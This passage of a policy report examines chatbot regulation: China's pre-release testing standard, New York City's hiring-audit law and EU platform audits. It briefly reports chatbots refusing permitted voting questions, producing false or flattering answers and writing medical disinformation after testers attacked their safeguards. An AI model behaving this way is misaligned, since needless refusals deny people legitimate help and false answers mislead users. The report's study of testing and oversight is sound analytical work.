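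The main legal tool against false answers is consumer protection law, which prohibits companies from deceiving customers about their products. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000, and the attorney general considered such claims likely to be misleading. Pieces denied wrongdoing. As a rule of thumb, supporting that figure would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors.

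This kind of law works well against exaggerated claims but less well against the errors themselves. A company is harder to accuse of deception if it advertises no accuracy rate and warns users to check every answer. The attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 wanted to treat false and flattering outputs as a consumer protection problem in their own right. Free speech protections could make that difficult when the false answer is about politics.

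US privacy law has an important gap for models trained on public data. California's privacy act lets people ask a company to delete or correct their personal information, and a 2024 amendment confirmed that an AI system can contain such information. But the act excludes much information that people have lawfully made public. A patient who posted about an illness on an open forum may therefore have fewer rights in California than in Europe, where personal information remains protected after publication. The federal health privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but generally not a chatbot company whose users describe their symptoms to it directly.

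California also requires a yearly cybersecurity audit from companies whose handling of personal data poses a significant risk, with the first reports due in April 2028. An audit could reveal that a chatbot company stores conversations carelessly, but it doesn't examine whether the company's model has memorised people's addresses. Companies may use an internal auditor who is sufficiently independent.

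### China tests the product before release

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company providing it must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this includes general chatbots. A company whose app is built on an already registered model can usually follow a simpler procedure. The rules do not cover a company that uses a model only internally, for example to screen its job applicants.

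The company can assess the service itself or hire someone else. It submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, and officials can test the service before approving it. GB/T 45654, a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out what to test. It is formally a recommendation, but companies follow it because it describes what the regulator expects. The table shows its main numerical limits.

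| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training text, checked by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
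| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or harming national unity, as well as terrorism, violence and harmful false information. The second covers discrimination based on traits such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health. The other three cover commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

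The list therefore covers all three harms, and a company has to show a result for them before release, which no American state requires. The last two rows of the table also make technical sense, because they prevent a company from passing by refusing everything. It has to answer at least 95% of a set of permitted questions, including some about China's political system and history, as well as sex, age and health.

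### What the pass marks allow

The limits allow more unacceptable material than they appear to. If 96% of 4,000 sampled training items are acceptable, 160 are not. The same share of a collection of 6 billion documents would be 240 million. A sample of 4,000 is also far too small to find rare problems, such as a patient's medical details. The software check covers many more items but can miss details written in ordinary sentences.

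A bigger problem is that combining the risks into one pass rate can hide failure on one of them. The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 on each of the others. If a bank had just 20 questions about leaks of personal information, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A chatbot could fail all ten and still score 99%. Requiring a separate pass rate for each risk would prevent this, though ten questions would be too few to measure one reliably.

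The standard's discrimination questions can catch an insulting stereotype, but its sampling does not require paired tests, so it would miss a chatbot that politely recommends lower salaries to women.

The government has an interest in which answers about politics count as acceptable, so a true statement about a protest could fail and an official falsehood could pass. A high pass rate is therefore not a general measure of truthfulness.

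### What is known of the effects

More than 300 generative AI services had registered in China by the end of 2024, so the registration requirement has not stopped companies from releasing chatbots. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test scores. Outsiders can't tell how many services failed at first, which risks they failed on, or whether the tests made later versions safer.

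The political effect is easier to see, because Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and commonly repeat the official position on Taiwan. The tests are probably one cause, but China's older censorship laws would push companies to make chatbots behave this way even without the tests.

There is less evidence of protection against other falsehoods. DeepSeek did badly when testers attacked its safeguards against medical disinformation, but this is weak evidence about the Chinese tests, because anyone can download its models and run them without the registered chatbot's filters. A fair evaluation would ask registered Chinese chatbots and foreign ones the same medical, privacy and paired hiring questions in Chinese, and publish separate results for each harm.

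## Have required audits worked, and is strict regulation worth its cost?

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and auditors have completed two rounds of checks on large online services under the EU's Digital Services Act. These schemes are the nearest precedents for the audits that campaigners want, although lawmakers designed neither with chatbots in mind.

### New York's hiring law

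Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

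The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing that result, though it may still be breaking discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't know how many of the 95% of employers without an audit report broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that sorts applicants purely by a tool's score would therefore need an audit, but one that uses the same software and treats the score as one of several equal factors would not.

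Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, has one that falls outside the definition, has posted the audit somewhere obscure, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". Finding 18 audits among 391 employers would mean 90% compliance if the law covered only 20 of them, but 6% if it covered 300.

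Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Published audits may therefore show better results than the average audit.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' smaller sample, 96% of ratios were above 0.8. Most of the apparent difference could come from counting ratios rather than audits. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each independently has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one below it is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

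Many ratios are also uncertain because applicants often don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 White applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.83, and another 20 applicants did not give their race. If s is the number selected from a group, n the number of applicants known to belong to it and x the number whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate is somewhere in this range:

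s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

If all 20 missing applicants were Black and the tool rejected them, the rate for Black applicants would be 50/120 and the ratio 0.69. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 0.97. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

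Some audits provided almost no information about real hiring. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so a company may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Applicants usually can't tell from the audit whether this is the case.

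### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. Neither review examined employers that had posted nothing.

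Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It agreed to check whether employers renew their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because the law makes such evidence very hard to obtain. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

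The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes increases in funding and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. These changes could lead to more penalties under Local Law 144, but they leave employers' discretion in place. A simple amendment would help more by requiring every large employer to file a statement of which hiring tools it uses and why each one is or isn't covered. Gerchick and colleagues also want the city to keep all audits in one public place, with version numbers for the tools, and to stop employers from overwriting old results.

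No one knows yet whether the law has reduced discrimination. It has created a market for auditors and made some selection rates public, which is more than most places have done. But it doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't require the paired tests that could show whether an applicant's name affects a language model's output.

### Auditing large platforms in Europe

The Digital Services Act avoids New York's main weakness because the European Commission publishes a list of the services that need an audit, including Facebook. In the first round, published in late 2024, auditors checked 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits.

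According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in the second round of audits. Yet only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. A service can receive a negative overall opinion for failing only a few of its many obligations.

The obligations to assess and reduce systemic risks matter most for bias, misinformation and privacy. On reducing risks, auditors gave 30% of services a positive opinion, 43% a positive opinion with comments and 9% a negative one. They reached no conclusion on about 17%. These figures are a poor guide to how safe the services are, because the auditors mostly checked procedures.

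*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that, under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. EY therefore repeated the law's wording or used Meta's own definitions. For example, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Meta's threshold for this began at seven violations in a year, and EY did not say whether that was reasonable. In its audit of YouTube, EY also declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms, though under the act auditors should be able to examine them.

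If an auditor took the same approach to a chatbot, it could confirm that OpenAI had a procedure for assessing risks to elections, that the right people had signed it and that the company had followed it, without testing whether ChatGPT gives the correct date for an election. ChatGPT's first audit is not due until around the beginning of 2028, so the Commission has time to require substantive tests.

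### What happened to the strict auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was the most critical auditor in the first round, giving negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks. Most other auditors avoided conclusions on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, arguing that it might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis in the act for avoiding these conclusions, and doing so removes the independent check from the services most likely to have a problem.

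X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks and hired another firm, BDO, for the next round. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, asks whether the companies have already captured the audits. One case can't establish that they have. Only two of the 19 original services changed auditors, and changing them can be healthy. But other companies will have noticed that X was able to replace a negative opinion with no opinion, without fixing what the first auditor had criticised.

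FTI also audits Pornhub, and has found it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. According to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, the company still refuses to verify ages across its site. The company argues that doing so would send users to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy, and although an auditor can reject that argument, it can't force the company to change.

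There are signs of improvement elsewhere. KPMG found that the share of negative audit opinions on the transparency of recommendation algorithms fell from 13–25%, depending on the obligation, to zero. For public databases of advertisements, the share fell from about 63% to 19%. Audits may well have contributed, since companies knew that someone would check again. However, the second round included new services, auditors' methods varied, and KPMG audits some platforms and has an interest in showing that the system works. The share of negative opinions also rose from 15% to 43% on one duty, telling people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content.

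The clearest changes followed action by the European Commission. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok promised a fuller advertisement database after an investigation, and that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for transparency failures. The audits seem most useful as a source of leads for a regulator willing to act on them. From the third round, they will also cover a code on disinformation, but only for companies that have signed it.

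### Why people trust financial audits

Supporters of AI audits often compare them to audits of company accounts. In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a column first published in the Chicago Tribune, James and Chase Malackowski recall that the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 built an auditing profession after the stock market crash. The laws led to rules on who could judge whether companies were sound, how auditors had to document their work and who had to sign the result, without themselves determining which companies were sound.

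Illinois has ordered annual audits from 2028, although AI auditing is not yet an organised profession. Auditors must be competent, but there is no licence, registry or disciplinary board for them. The Malackowskis say accounting firms know how to check a company against a written standard but need expertise in advanced models. Specialist AI evaluators have that expertise, but they are used to testing models rather than companies, and many have research relationships with the developers. Although the Malackowskis run an AI assurance company and would benefit from the profession they propose, they describe the gap accurately.

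The trade group NetChoice (2026) used the same gap to oppose the Illinois bill, calling the audit an impossible obligation on an unrealistic timeline. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the 2028 start gives auditors and developers time to prepare. New York City's experience partly supports this reply, because it suggests that a legal requirement can create auditors quickly. Gerchick and colleagues found 11 firms doing bias audits within about 16 months of the city's law taking effect, though one of them used random numbers.

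The lack of standards is therefore a bigger problem than the lack of firms. Two accountants who ask a bank to confirm a cash balance should arrive at the same figure, but two auditors of a chatbot can choose different questions and honestly reach opposite conclusions about bias. The Malackowskis give another precedent that may fit better, the Chicago Board of Trade, which made grain easier to sell by defining standard grades and having inspectors apply them. Agreeing on a set of voting questions and a way to score the answers would be a similar step. The questions would have to change regularly, since companies can train a model on known ones.

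Financial audits also have readers with money at stake. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois act to securities law because the act leaves the public to judge what companies disclose. Investors can sell their shares after a bad report, but a rejected applicant has no comparable response and may never learn that a report exists.

### The case against strict regulation

**Compliance costs favour the largest firms.** A safety team, a legal department and an annual audit take up a much larger share of a small company's income than of OpenAI's. The newsletter article *Auditing The Unauditable* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law because it requires what they already do and will burden their challengers more. If so, regulation could leave the public with fewer chatbots to choose from and the remaining companies with less pressure to improve.

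Illinois addressed part of this problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. A $1 million audit would cost a company just above that threshold 0.2% of its revenue, compared with 20% for a start-up with $5 million in revenue. Exemptions are harder to justify for hiring tools, because a small vendor can screen many applicants. For those tools, keeping the required test cheap is a better solution. Paired tests can cost very little, and a vendor could pay for one audit that covers all its customers, provided each customer also checks its own results.

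**States may impose conflicting rules.** Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. If all fifty states defined a covered model or a reportable incident differently, companies would use up money they could spend on testing, and the strictest state could in effect set policy for the whole country. This hasn't happened yet for advanced models. DLA Piper (2026), in a note on the Illinois act, finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar apart from the audit. The complaint is stronger for hiring, where New York City requires published ratios while several states have different rules on notice, discrimination and testing. A national standard would solve this if it were at least as protective. Cancelling state laws without replacing them would end the conflict but also remove the protection.

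**Delay and excessive caution also harm people.** This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients a chatbot would have helped. Suppose a hospital chatbot each month persuades 30 patients to seek urgent care they would have put off, and wrongly reassures 5 who would otherwise have come in. A six-month delay would deprive 180 patients of that benefit and spare 30 the false reassurance, for a net loss of 150. If an audit then cut the wrong reassurances from five a month to one, the improvement would take just over three years to make up for the delay.

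The chatbot could just as easily reassure 30 people wrongly and help 5, in which case waiting would be better. A hospital can find out which is true by testing the chatbot with a small group while nurses check its advice. The objection also applies mainly to approval before release, because annual audits in Illinois and under the Digital Services Act take place while the product remains available.

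Over-refusal is a more immediate danger, as the test of seven AI services showed when Spanish voting questions went unanswered. Audits should therefore penalise needless refusals, as China's national standard already does.

**Governments could decide what counts as misinformation.** A government that can punish falsehoods can also punish criticism by calling it false. It may not even need a ban, because a company that risks a fine of 6% of its worldwide turnover and doesn't know what is allowed will probably make its chatbot avoid the subject. As in China, the same test can end up covering both accuracy and political control. Officials also make honest mistakes, and a chatbot required to agree with them would repeat those mistakes to millions of people.

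Defenders of the Digital Services Act can point out that X was fined over its advertising database and misleading verification badges, not over anyone's opinions. Illinois avoids the problem by leaving misinformation out of its law. Neither point fully answers the objection, because the European duty to assess risks to public debate has no settled limits. A sensible compromise would limit compulsory accuracy tests to questions with a checkable answer, such as the date of a registration deadline, and publish the answers so that anyone can challenge them. Independent groups could test contested claims but would have no power to punish.

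**A weak audit can be worse than none**, because an employer who trusts it may stop looking for discrimination. This objection has the best evidence of the five. One vendor of hiring software claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result green. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by one firm that described a tool as having failed, even where the firm lacked demographic data for most applicants.

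But these faults can be fixed, most of them cheaply. A law could ban random test data, require auditors to report the number of missing applicants next to every ratio, and forbid the word "passed" where there is no pass mark. If legislators are unwilling to add such rules, they would do better not to require the audit.

### Alternatives to a required audit

Liability works best against biased decisions, because the employer is identifiable, discrimination law already exists, and a court can order the release of hiring records. It works badly against misinformation, because a voter who misses a deadline because of false information has little to gain from a lawsuit. Liability can also discourage voluntary audits, since a claimant could use the results as evidence. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour for audits done under a local law. A limited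 safe harbour could protect employers who publish a bad result and promptly correct the tool, while still letting rejected applicants sue over the harm already done.

Disclosure is most useful for privacy. A company knows whether it trains on conversations and how long it keeps them, and a user who learns this can change a setting or withhold a medical detail. Disclosure does much less for bias, as Local Law 144 shows. The law relies on applicants to read audits and avoid unfair tools, but few can pass up a chance at a job because of an impact ratio, even if they find it.

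Incident reporting also suits privacy best, because a single leaked address is enough to show that something went wrong. It can help with misinformation too, if an election office can report a wrong date and the company has to reply. Hardly anyone would report a biased rejection, because it looks like any other rejection. US state laws on advanced models now require incident reports about catastrophic risks, but a useful scheme for these three harms would need a much lower threshold for reporting.

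Large buyers can address bias well through purchasing conditions. A city or hospital group can refuse to buy a tool unless the vendor allows paired tests, supplies records of the tool's decisions and reports each change of model. These conditions would fill a gap in New York's law, which makes employers responsible for software even though someone else usually owns its data and inner workings. Small employers have less bargaining power, and people using free chatbots have none.

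Outside testing that no law requires works best for misinformation, since anyone can ask a chatbot a question and check the answer. Journalists and charities already do this faster than any annual audit could, and Microsoft improved Copilot's election answers after one such test. But companies can ignore the results, as the developers of three chatbots apparently did when Menz and colleagues reported that their products wrote cancer disinformation. A law could require companies to acknowledge such reports and publish a response within a month, which would cost far less than an audit. Testers would still lack the hiring records or training data they need to investigate bias and privacy, and a legal right of access to those is hard to replace.
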